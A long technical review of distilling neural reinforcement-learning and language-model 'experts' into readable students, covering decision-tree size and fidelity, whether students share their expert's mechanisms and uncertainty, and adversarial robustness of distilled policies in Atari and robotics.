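A solver can check trees that are too long for a person to read comfortably. The 769-node Pong tree is long, but unweighted DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score of 21. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a distilled tree scored 4,014 points to its expert's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with about 1,800 questions for each agent at a depth of 15, and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

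A tree's size depends partly on the tests its nodes can use. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a grid where the correct move is left below the diagonal and right above it. An ordinary tree tests one coordinate at a time, so it has to build the diagonal out of steps, which takes 9 nodes on a 5 by 5 grid and 21 on a 10 by 10 grid. If the tree can test a weighted sum of the two coordinates, three nodes are enough for either grid.

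Vasic and colleagues built students that use a linear formula of this kind to choose which of several small trees picks the action. On cart-pole, their student amounted to a single rule that pushes right if a weighted sum of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, with fixed weights, is above −1. It agreed with the neural expert in over 99% of states, compared with 97% for a VIPER tree of depth 6, but both achieved the maximum score in ordinary play. Verification took about 5 to 12 seconds for versions with two small trees and up to 336 seconds for versions with eight.

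Readability also depends on which inputs the student uses. A tree over thousands of pixels would be meaningless to a person, so researchers usually give Atari students the positions of named objects. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) turned neural policies into sets of if-then rules and tested them with both true object positions and positions detected by a neural network. In Boxing, the rules scored 91.2 with true positions, close to the neural policy's 93.0, but only 51.8 with detected ones. In Pong, the best rule set scored 15.0 with true positions and 14.4 with detected ones. People can read the rules in either case, but the network that detects the objects is still opaque.

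Grandien and colleagues also found that converting a network into rules could greatly reduce its performance. When they first shortened the list of object relations, one Pong policy's score fell from 19.0 to 15.0 after conversion. With the full list, a similar policy fell from 17.4 to 4.8, and another with a smaller network fell from 17.0 to −15.8. Each score is an average over only five episodes, but the largest drops are too big to be noise.

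### Forty thousand students

Results from a few hand-picked tasks show little about how often distillation into a readable policy works. Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 distilled policies: 35,000 for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated MuJoCo robots such as HalfCheetah, and 400 for Atari games with named objects. The experts were publicly available neural policies, and the students were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees that can test weighted sums of inputs, and very small neural networks.

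Kohler and colleagues had to rewrite each policy as plain code before measuring its running time and length. Without this step, policies of the same type had almost the same running time and size however many parameters they had, which contradicts studies in which people found large trees harder to follow than small ones. After the rewriting, trees were easier to read than neural networks as measured by running time, but a small network could be easier than a tree as measured by length. These measures don't account for whether the numbers in a policy mean anything to the reader, and Kohler and colleagues checked them against the conclusions of earlier user studies without running a user study themselves.

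In classic control, the students almost always matched their experts. On the MuJoCo robots and the Atari games, they fell short on average, even with the best distillation method for each group. These averages include trees with as few as four questions, so they don't show that a readable policy is impossible. Some fairly readable students passed the threshold for solving Pong, which has 20 values in each state, and HalfCheetah, which has 17. No student solved Seaquest, which has 180. When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict how complex a successful policy would be, the number of values in the state was its most important input.

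No type of student was best in every environment. Small neural networks did better in classic control, and trees did better in the Atari games. On LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land softly, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing return. In Pong, only policies below a certain complexity solved the game.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) reports returns for individual tasks, with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. On Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line, the expert scored −84 and the tree −86. On MountainCar, they scored −101 and −102. The gap was much wider on the walking and running robots. The expert scored 8,898 on HalfCheetah and the tree 5,023, while on Walker2d they scored 3,917 and 1,815. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on tree size is probably the cause.

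How much such a gap matters depends on the goal. Kohler and colleagues count HalfCheetah as solved at 3,000 points, and by that standard Ringer and Tokic's tree solved it with 56% of its expert's return. Bastani and colleagues' tree achieved 96% of its expert's return, but it was several times larger and its expert was less than half as good. A more skilful expert may well be harder to compress into a tree.

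### When the expert is too complex for the student

In the corridor, the student's best available policy ignored the expert. To find out how often this happens in less artificial tasks, we need to know the best policy that a tree of a given size can represent. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) introduces OMDT, a method that can calculate this policy.

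OMDT uses no expert and instead gives the whole problem to an optimisation program. The unknowns are the tree's questions, the action at each leaf, and x(s, a), which measures how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps counting slightly less. The program maximises the total of x(s, a) times the reward, under two sets of conditions. The agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, and x(s, a) must be zero unless the tree chooses a in s. Given enough time, the program finds the best tree of a given size and proves that none is better.

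Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 small tasks, allowing each tree at most eight leaves. VIPER's expert was an optimal policy, calculated exactly, so the expert's mistakes can't explain a poor result. The table gives some of the returns with a two-hour limit, on a scale where 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is that of the best policy of any size.

| Task | Number of states | Tree copied from the expert (VIPER) | Tree optimised directly (OMDT) |
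|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The frozen lake is the clearest example of what goes wrong. The agent has to cross a slippery grid without falling into holes, and each move may carry it sideways. The expert often passes through the right-hand side of the grid, and VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy the expert's moves there. But the resulting tree could not follow the expert's route closely enough to reach that side, so those leaves were wasted and too few remained to avoid the holes on the left. The directly optimised tree used its leaves only for the parts of the grid it visited.

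DAgger's loop is meant to prevent this by collecting the states that the student reaches, but VIPER also keeps all the data from earlier rounds, including the expert's own episodes. More fundamentally, each label is the action the expert would take, which may be the first step of a plan that the student can't carry out.

The XOR gap in the table has a different cause. In that task, the right action depends on two numbers together, so no single question even partly separates the actions. CART adds questions one at a time, so it has no good first question to choose. A better tree-fitting algorithm might close the gap with the same expert.

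In 8 of the 13 tasks, OMDT's small trees performed nearly as well as the best policy of any size. In a three-dimensional navigation task, a tree with 7 questions performed as well as a 68-question tree that copied the optimal policy exactly. When a good simple policy exists, a student can be readable even if the expert is complex, but copying the expert may not be the way to find that policy.

### Is the expert needed at all?

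OMDT needs a complete description of the task, including the probability of every possible change of state, and its running time can grow exponentially. It proved its tree was the best in only 7 of the 13 tasks. In tic-tac-toe, the largest task, it still performed much worse than VIPER after two hours. Such a description is rarely available for a robot or a video game, so direct methods have to learn by trial and error there.

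Reinforcement learning is harder with decision trees than with neural networks. Training a network relies on small changes to its weights producing small changes in its behaviour. In a tree, shifting one threshold slightly usually changes nothing, while replacing the first question can change the action in almost every state. In tests by Bastani and colleagues, an early method that retrained a tree directly during reinforcement learning averaged 104 out of 200 on cart-pole after 200,000 episodes. VIPER achieved the maximum score, and its episode count included the episodes used to train its expert.

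*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) proposed a way around this difficulty. The agent starts each decision knowing nothing about the state and can either ask a question about one of the state's numbers, for a small penalty, or take an action. The questions it learns to ask form a tree. The paper reports smaller trees and higher rewards than distillation from an expert. But Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, found that this approach could fail on tiny problems. They tested it with two deep learning algorithms on tasks that a balanced tree of depth two solves perfectly, each with 16 data points and two numbers per point. Neither algorithm consistently found the best tree.

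Later methods have done better. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) describes DTPO, which repeatedly refits a decision tree. In each round, the current tree acts for 10,000 steps, the algorithm calculates how the action probabilities in those states should change to increase the return, and CART fits a new tree to the changed probabilities. At the end, each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

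Over 17 tasks with at most 16 leaves, DTPO and VIPER performed about equally well on average, but each did better on different tasks. VIPER's results depended on how well its expert, a deep Q-network, performed. In a navigation task where the expert scored 0, VIPER also scored 0, while DTPO scored 49. On Pendulum, where the expert did well, VIPER scored −207 and DTPO −628. On the 12 by 12 frozen lake, VIPER scored 0.62, close to its expert's 0.64, while DTPO scored 0.15. This VIPER tree was allowed twice as many leaves as the one that did badly against OMDT, which suggests that a modest increase in size can recover much of the performance lost by copying. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different experts and scales.

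*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger advantage for direct training. Its method, SYMPOL, uses the tree's yes-or-no answers when the agent acts but treats them as gradual when calculating how to adjust the thresholds, so ordinary neural-network training methods work on a tree. On Pendulum, SYMPOL's trees scored −323, compared with −854 for the better of two sizes of distilled tree and −191 for a neural policy. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, while those distilled trees averaged 292.

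But on LunarLander, SYMPOL scored −57, far below the neural policy's 241, though ahead of the distilled trees at −150 and −197. On an easier task, MountainCar with a continuously adjustable engine, the distilled trees scored 96 and 97, slightly more than SYMPOL's 94. Training a tree without an expert avoids the losses from copying, but a small tree still limits performance and is still difficult to train.

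Training without an expert can still involve a neural network. Both DTPO and SYMPOL train a network to estimate returns, use its estimates to decide which actions to encourage, and discard it when training ends. The network is as opaque as an expert would be, but it estimates the returns of the tree's own policy, so the tree never has to imitate a policy that is too complex for it.

Linear policies, like trees, are readable and can be trained directly. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple random search over linear policies solved MuJoCo tasks. HalfCheetah has 17 measurements and six motors, so a linear policy for it has about a hundred numbers and fits on a page. A person may still struggle to see why those numbers make the robot run.

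Training can also use the expert and the reward at different stages. Ringer and Tokic first distil the expert into a large tree, then use the reward to prune it. They run the tree, count how often the agent reaches each node, and remove the least-used nodes. They then run the smaller tree and keep the change only if the return stays above a set limit. The second run is necessary because some rarely reached nodes are crucial, for the same reason that VIPER gives some states a high weight.

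In a version of LunarLander with continuously adjustable engines, the expert scored 262 and the full tree, with 1,024 leaves, scored 237. After pruning, a tree with 126 leaves scored 164 and one with 32 leaves scored 206. Scores vary so much between episodes that the smaller tree's higher score may be due to chance. Even so, the 32-leaf tree did far better than the directly trained and distilled trees in Marton and colleagues' test on the standard version of the game. The tasks and training differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence that an expert can be most useful for finding a large tree that works, and that the reward is then a better guide than the expert for deciding what to prune.

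## Does reading the student explain the expert?

A tree pruned for return may no longer behave much like its expert. This is harmless if the tree will replace the expert. But if the expert stays in use, the tree can mislead people who read it to learn how the expert decides.

### Replacing the expert or explaining it

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argued that researchers often confuse these two aims. An engineer who wants to replace the expert needs a readable student with a high return, and can discard the expert afterwards. An engineer who wants to explain the expert needs a student with high *fidelity*, meaning that its actions agree with the expert's on a specified set of states. In that case the student's own return doesn't matter, except that performing better than the expert is a bad sign, because the student may not reproduce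 the faults the engineer was looking for.

The distinction goes back to Zhou's 2004 critique of methods for extracting rules from neural networks. If a network makes mistakes, rules that copy it perfectly will make the same mistakes. With agents, fidelity also depends on whether the engineer measures it in the states the student reaches or the states the expert reaches. Student-driven distillation improves agreement in the student's states, which is what a student needs to replace the expert. The expert may rarely visit those states, so agreement there can reveal little about how the expert normally behaves.

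### A student that agrees in 99% of states

Suppose a warehouse robot has a camera and a warning lamp, and a motion sensor switches the lamp on when somebody steps in front of the robot. The expert brakes whenever the lamp is lit, but its engineers don't know this. They distil it into a readable student whose rule is "brake if the camera shows a person ahead". The table compares the two policies in 1,000 states.

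| Situation | Number of states | Expert | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person ahead, lamp lit | 100 | brakes | brakes |
| Nobody ahead, lamp off | 890 | drives on | drives on |
| Person ahead, lamp off | 5 | drives on | brakes |
| Nobody ahead, lamp lit | 5 | brakes | drives on |

The student agrees with the expert in 99% of states, but its rule is the wrong explanation of why the expert brakes. The student also drives better than the expert. If the penalty is 100 for a collision and 1 for a needless stop, the expert's penalties over these states total 505 and the student's total zero. A second student with the rule "brake if the lamp is lit" would explain the expert correctly and agree with it everywhere, but it would also incur penalties of 505, making it a worse replacement for the expert than the first student. If the lamp never failed while the engineers were recording, both students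 would match every recorded action, so agreement could not show which rule the expert follows.

In practice, the student with the highest fidelity to the expert may not get the highest return. Bewley describes decision trees distilled from driving policies. The largest trees chose the same action as the original policies more than 99.9% of the time on unseen data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

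A student can move closer to the expert on one measure of fidelity and further away on another. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a MountainCar expert into trees of increasing depth. Deeper trees chose the expert's action in more states, but their returns differed slightly more from the expert's when both started from the same points. Agreement on actions can still matter, since students of another type that matched at most about 60% of the expert's actions in a racing game were practically unusable.

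### From the student's reasons to the expert's

The argument that a faithful student explains its expert needs four premises:

1. The student takes the same actions as the expert in the states where someone has compared them.
2. It would also do so in the other states that the explanation is supposed to cover.
3. Policies that take the same actions compute them in the same way.
4. People can work out correctly how the student computes its actions.

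If all four hold, a description of the student's mechanism also describes the expert's. But the step from equal actions to equal mechanisms does not hold in general, since a lookup table can drive the car in MountainCar exactly as the three-line rule does. Distillation may still tend to produce similar mechanisms, but that claim needs evidence.

An explanation that only describes behaviour doesn't need this step. For example, "the robot would have stopped if the person had been closer" requires only that the student and expert agree in the relevant states.

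### Students often fail to match their experts

Getting a student to agree with its expert can be hard, even when a perfect copy is possible. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled an image classifier into a network of the same design, so the student could have matched it exactly by having the same weights. On new images from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the student chose the expert's category less than 80% of the time, even with extra synthetic images in its training data. Agreement was over 99% when they used a much smaller network and handwritten digits.

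Two accurate classifiers will often agree because both are right, even if neither copied the other. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distilled students from a separate expert. These students often agreed with the original expert nearly as much as its own students did.

The main obstacle was the training process. A smaller classifier with the same architecture as its expert agreed with it on only 79% of the training images, and training for about 17 times as long raised this to 83%. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the expert's final weights. When the expert's share was 25% or less, the student still disagreed with the expert on many images. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

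More faithful students weren't always more accurate. When the expert and student had the same design, adding synthetic images increased their agreement but reduced the student's accuracy. These results concern classifiers with 100 possible answers, and a tree that chooses among a few driving actions can match its expert far more closely. But the results do show that a student large enough to copy its expert won't necessarily do so.

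### Testing the explanation on the expert

If the expert is still available, engineers can use the student to form hypotheses about the expert, then test them on the expert itself. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) did this with experts that drove simulated cars or played Pong from images. The students were small networks that received the positions of objects instead of images, along with the objects' speeds in the driving tasks. For a given state, the method searched for a small change that would make the student act differently, such as moving the car in front closer so that the student changes lane. It then redrew the altered scene as an image and gave it to the expert. An explanation counted as valid only if the expert switched to the same action as the student.

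On a highway, 87–97% of the explanations were valid for the expert, depending on how the expert had learned. At a roundabout, 61–87% were. One roundabout student earned at least 97% of its expert's reward, but only 68% of the explanations based on it were valid for the expert. Some of these failures may come from the search, which doesn't always find a change that alters even the student's action. Still, the student's high reward didn't guarantee that its explanations applied to the expert.

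Proofs about the student also need checking against the expert. A solver examining VIPER's simplified Pong tree found a ball that the tree would miss, but the neural expert returned it.

Such tests can miss the effect of an input that the student doesn't receive. In the warehouse, one trial with a person ahead and the lamp off would refute the rule "brake for people". But if the student receives only people's positions, no explanation based on it will include the lamp, so the engineers have to think of that trial themselves.

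### Chess without the search

Chess allows a direct comparison of mechanisms because people know how one of the experts, the chess engine Stockfish 16, works. It examines many possible sequences of moves before choosing a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each of 15.3 billion moves, in positions from ten million human games. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. The network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without examining any sequences of moves.

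The student network acquired much of Stockfish's strength without its search procedure. Against people on the website Lichess, the student reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates was rated 2711. That gap implies an expected score of about 9% for the student against its expert. The student solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with Stockfish's 99.8%.

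The student also had faults that came from how Ruoss and colleagues set up the training, so they would be misleading as evidence about Stockfish. It could accidentally draw a game by repeating a position, because its input left out the game's earlier moves. In winning positions it sometimes switched aimlessly between plans, because the training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five.

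A network that runs no search may still look ahead internally. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose network learns to predict which moves the engine's search will favour. Cruz found that in some positions, the network processes information about the board up to seven moves ahead. So a student trained on move preferences alone can develop something like part of its expert's method.

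Finding such a method inside a network doesn't prove that the method decides the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found puzzles that Leela's network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. The look-ahead works normally in these positions, but later layers shift the choice towards safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The search would have put almost all the weight on the correct move in these positions, so the network's excessive caution didn't reflect the search's choices.

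### Which mechanisms survive in language models?

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) directly compares the parts of an expert and its student. The expert was GPT-2, an early language model with 12 layers and 124 million weights, and the student was DistilGPT-2, with 6 layers and 82 million weights. Each layer has 12 "attention heads", units that carry information from one place in the text to another. The task was to continue a series of numbers scattered through a text, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2."

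To find out which parts mattered, they used *ablation*: they replaced a part's output with its average over texts with scrambled numbers, so that it no longer carried information about the series. They then measured how much this reduced the network's preference for the correct next number over the last number in the text, defined as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The table shows the change for the most important types of head.

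| What the head does | Expert | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | −28% | no such head |
| Detects numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves numbers to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Helps find the next number | −35% | −78% |

The student depended much more on each head than the expert, which had other parts that could partly compensate for a missing one. The student almost lost its ability without its number-detecting head, but it would be wrong to infer that the expert also depends on a single head.

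The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the student's preference was weaker to begin with (3.75, compared with 6.12 for the expert). In absolute terms, removing number detection reduced the preference by about 2.0 in the expert and 3.3 in the student, while removing the heads that move numbers reduced it by 2.5 and 2.7, respectively.

Haskins and Adams also found that one block in the student did the work of two in the expert. In two other pairs of language models, the average ablation damaged the student about 2.6 and 2.7 times as much as the expert. None of these comparisons included a small network trained without an expert, so the students' dependence on fewer parts may come from their size rather than from distillation.

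Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, tested an expert, GPT-2, and its student, DistilGPT-2, on two other tasks, with opposite results. In the first, the models had to complete texts such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with the right name, here "Anna". The expert preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and the student only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. The expert relies on attention heads in its later layers for this task, and no head in the student had taken over their role. In the second task, the models had to complete a date range with a later year. The student was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the expert, and the attention pattern of one of its heads closely matched that of a head in the expert, with a correlation of 0.945.

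That matching head is weak evidence that copying outputs transfers mechanisms. DistilGPT-2 began training with weights copied from every other layer of GPT-2, so the shared mechanism was probably already there when distillation began. In all three pairs of heads in the table, the two heads have the same number within their layers, as copying the weights would produce. With 12 heads in each layer, this would happen by chance about once in 1,700 times. One of these pairs is the match that Faumi and Sumanathilaka found.

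There is better evidence that distillation itself has some effect. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) found that distilled students shared more of the expert's most influential interactions between inputs than did students trained without an expert, and discarded many other interactions. Ojha and colleagues' heat maps for image classifiers also showed a partial resemblance between student and expert.

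*Circuit Distillation* (2025) strengthens the resemblance by adding a loss term that aligns internal parts of the student with those of the expert. Students trained this way outperformed students trained on outputs alone. But the method needs access to the expert's internal calculations and a way to match its parts to the student's, so it is least useful when people know nothing about how the expert works. There is also no general measure of the resemblance. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026), which proposes distilling opaque models of the brain into structured ones that scientists can study, lists fidelity criteria beyond output accuracy as an open challenge.

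### Whose uncertainty is it?

A student's confidence, like its mechanism, can mislead readers about the expert. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distinguish the spread of answers within one student from the differences between students trained in the same way. Suppose an expert at a crossroads turns right 80% of the time, and each student learns from a single recorded action there. A student that fits its record exactly will always turn right or always turn left. Two such students have a 32% chance of disagreeing (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), although each is certain. The expert's uncertainty appears only as disagreement between students, so reading one student can't reveal it.

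Cui and Pei found a milder version of this when they distilled GPT-2 into DistilGPT-2 on biomedical questions, using one sampled answer per question. The students' answers varied less than the expert's. But in another test, where 20 students had the same initial weights and training answers, each student's answers varied slightly more than the expert's. Small random changes to the initial weights made students differ more from one another, so a student's confidence depends partly on where its training started.

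The results were more reassuring for small classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The students' average uncertainty was close to the expert's, even though they had trained only on the expert's top answer for each image. But those answers contained no probabilities, so the students can't have copied the expert's uncertainty directly. More likely, the same images were difficult for the students and the expert.

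Collecting several answers from the expert helps. If its answers are numbers with random noise of variance σ², the average of k answers has variance σ²/k, so four answers halve the typical error. For the language models, training on three answers per question instead of one raised the R² between the expert's variability and the student's from 0.07 to 0.11. Giving more weight to the less variable of the two models raised it to 0.13, which is still very weak. To find out how certain an expert is, it is better to read its own probabilities or, if it outputs only answers, to run it many times on the same input.

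## Can a fragile expert teach a robust student?

Demonstrations seldom include the false observations that expose an expert's fragility, so a student trained on those demonstrations may not copy the weakness. But the student doesn't learn to handle such observations either, and it can have weaknesses of its own.

### Disturbances and their size limit

An *adversarial disturbance* is a small change to an observation, chosen to make a policy act badly. A limit, ε, keeps it small. Most studies apply the limit to each number in the observation separately, so the permitted false readings of a state s are

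$$B_\varepsilon(s) = \{\tilde s : |\tilde s_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

In Atari games, a pixel's brightness usually runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a limit of 1/255, about 0.004, allows a change of one step. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested attacks on policies for four Atari games, trained with three algorithms. In many cases, attacks with a limit of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. Changes this small disappear when a computer stores the image in the usual 8-bit format.

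Tiny changes to an input can add up to a large effect. An Atari policy typically receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Suppose it computes an action's score as a weighted sum of these numbers, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.004 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 28,224 × 0.004 × 0.01, or about 1.13. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical shift would be only about 0.007.

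A neural network often behaves like a weighted sum when its input changes only slightly. The fast gradient sign method calculates which direction is harmful for each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes several smaller steps and recalculates the directions after each one.

### A flaw that the student misses

Suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct action is "left" below 0.70 and "right" above it. The expert is correct everywhere except between 0.50 and 0.51, where it goes right. Ten demonstrations, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, all miss this interval. The student, a decision tree with one split, puts its threshold at 0.70, halfway between the last "left" at 0.65 and the first "right" at 0.75, so it is correct everywhere.

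If an attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.02, the expert's reading can fall in the sliver for any true state from 0.48 to 0.53, so a flaw in 1% of states can cause errors in 5% of them. Both policies are also vulnerable within 0.02 of the threshold at 0.70. In total, the expert can be wrong in 9% of states and the student in 4%.

The student doesn't learn the expert's flaw because no demonstration shows it and because a one-question tree can't represent it. Either reason would have been enough. With 1,000 evenly spaced demonstrations, about ten fall in the sliver, but the best threshold for a one-question tree is still 0.70. Moving the threshold to 0.50 would fit those ten but get about 190 others wrong. A larger tree trained on the original ten demonstrations would also miss the flaw, since one question already fits them all. But a three-question tree trained on 1,000 demonstrations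 can fit every label by copying the sliver, which makes it as fragile as the expert.

A student network that takes images as input can represent a vast number of such slivers, and no set of demonstrations covers all the images close to the recorded ones. The student may therefore develop slivers that the expert doesn't have. One remedy is to include disturbed readings in the student's training, each labeled with the expert's action in the true state. If the true state is 0.49 and the disturbed reading is 0.505, the label should be "left". The expert's action for the reading itself is "right", and using that as the label would teach the student the flaw.

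### Robustness from the student's own training

Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used labels of this kind. Their system trains a deep Q-network and a student of the same design side by side. The student plays the game, the Q-network learns from the student's experience in the ordinary way, and the student learns to choose the action with the highest Q-value even when its own view is disturbed. In its basic form, the student's loss is

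$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \ln \pi_\theta\big(a_E(s)\,|\,\tilde s\big),$$

where a_E(s) is the Q-network's preferred action in the true state and s̃ is a disturbed reading found by a PGD attack on the student. Fischer and colleagues point out that copying the Q-network is not a defence by itself. Its advantage is that the Q-network can keep learning from true observations, because training a Q-network directly on disturbed ones severely harms its performance.

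They tested the system on five Atari games with a limit of 0.004 and a four-step attack. The table gives average scores over 15 games.

| Game | Ordinary Q-network | Ordinary Q-network, attacked | Robust student | Robust student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 27.9 |
| Bank Heist | 222 | 3 | 113 | 121 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 93.3 | 70.3 |
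| Road Runner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 | 9,293 |

The ordinary Q-network in the table is a separate agent from the student's expert. The expert learned by the same method and was probably fragile too, but these scores don't measure that directly.

Fischer and colleagues also trained students whose robustness they could prove. For a given limit on the disturbance, their method calculates the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could take. If the lowest possible score of the chosen action is above the highest possible score of every other action, no disturbance within the limit can change the choice. On average, these students provably kept the same action when every pixel changed by up to 1.1 to 2.0 brightness steps, depending on the game. For the ordinary Q-network, the figure was 0.001 steps or less. Training for the guarantee lowered scores in some games, to 5.1 in Pong and 5,167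 in Road Runner. Like the limits calculated for the Pong tree, the guarantee covers single actions and not the return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) is part of newer work that seeks guarantees about a policy's performance under disturbance.

### Widening the gap between actions

Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make students robust without showing them any attacks. Their method, adversary-agnostic policy distillation, uses a frozen expert and a fixed record of 100,000 states.

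The method is based on the gap G(s) between the student's probability for the expert's action and its probability for the next most likely action. For small disturbances, the gap in the worst case is approximately

$$G(s) - \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial G}{\partial s_i}\right|.$$

The sum measures how sensitive the gap is to the pixels. Suppose it is 100 and the gap is 0.2. A change of one brightness step per pixel can reduce the gap by 100/255, about 0.39, which is enough to change the action. A gap of 0.8 would survive one step but not three. The student can therefore become more robust by widening the gap or by reducing its sensitivity, and the loss rewards both:

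$$L = L_{gap} + \beta\left\|\frac{\partial L_{gap}}{\partial s}\right\|, \qquad L_{gap} = -\pi_\theta(a_E|s)^{\eta}\,H(s).$$

H(s) is the entropy of the other actions' probabilities after they are rescaled to add up to 1. It is highest when those probabilities are equal. For example, if the student gives the expert's action a probability of 0.7 and three other actions split the rest evenly, each gets 0.1, and the gap between the expert's action and the next most likely one is 0.6. If one of the three gets all of the remaining 0.3, the gap is 0.4. The method needs at least three actions, because with two, H is always zero and the student learns nothing. The constants η and β balance the parts of the loss.

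Qu and colleagues attacked both the experts and the students distilled from them, a more direct test than Fischer and colleagues' comparison. Under attack, the experts' scores fell to nearly 0 in Freeway and Road Runner and to −21, the minimum, in Pong. The students scored 34.0 in Freeway, 32,076 in Road Runner and 21.0 in Pong under a ten-step attack with a perturbation limit of 1/255. With a limit of 3/255, they scored 33.5, 32,396 and 18.2. Without an attack, the students scored lower than their experts in Boxing and Road Runner.

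The students may be less robust than these scores suggest. All the attacks used gradients to find harmful directions, and the loss trains the student to have small gradients. A network's gradient can be almost zero at a recorded state even though its action changes a short distance away. An attack that follows gradients may miss that change. Qu and colleagues argue that a wide gap reduces this problem, but their proof uses only a linear approximation.

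*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, classes the method as "defensive distillation" and cautions that such defences may remain vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. One check would be to compute disturbances on a different network and apply them to the student. If they did more damage than a direct attack, the direct attack must have missed a weakness.

A policy can also become robust without distillation. In Qu and colleagues' comparison, an agent that Zhang and colleagues trained directly scored 30.0 in Freeway, 44,732 in Road Runner and 21.0 in Pong under the same ten-step attack. Recent work also tends to train policies against disturbances without an expert. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that earlier methods for keeping a policy's actions consistent under disturbance were not robust enough against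 stronger attacks.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another difficulty with direct training. Attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable, so the agent has nothing to learn from, while weak attacks produce little robustness. An expert can help because its action in the true state remains a usable label however strong the attack on the student is.

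### Shared weaknesses without a shared expert

Huang and colleagues also attacked policies without using their weights. They computed disturbances on one policy and applied them to another trained from different initial weights or with a different algorithm. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the target, but in most games they still reduced the score significantly, even across algorithms. None of these policies had learned from another, so an expert and a student can share a weakness for reasons other than distillation.

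One reason may be that policies for the same task rely on the same cues. When Huang and colleagues limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, the most effective disturbance in one Pong position added a fake ball below the real one. Any policy that follows the ball might react to it. In most combinations of game and algorithm, disturbances of this type worked almost as well across algorithms as direct attacks did.

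A student can also be fragile when its expert probably isn't. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked five kinds of robot-arm policy trained by behaviour cloning on human demonstrations. They added one fixed pattern to every camera image, with its strength limited to 0.0625. Success at lifting a cube fell from 97% to 7% for the simplest policy and from 100% to 47% for a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. The diffusion policy's success at moving a can into a bin fell from 97% to 0%. The human demonstrators probably wouldn't have failed at these tasks because of such a faint pattern.

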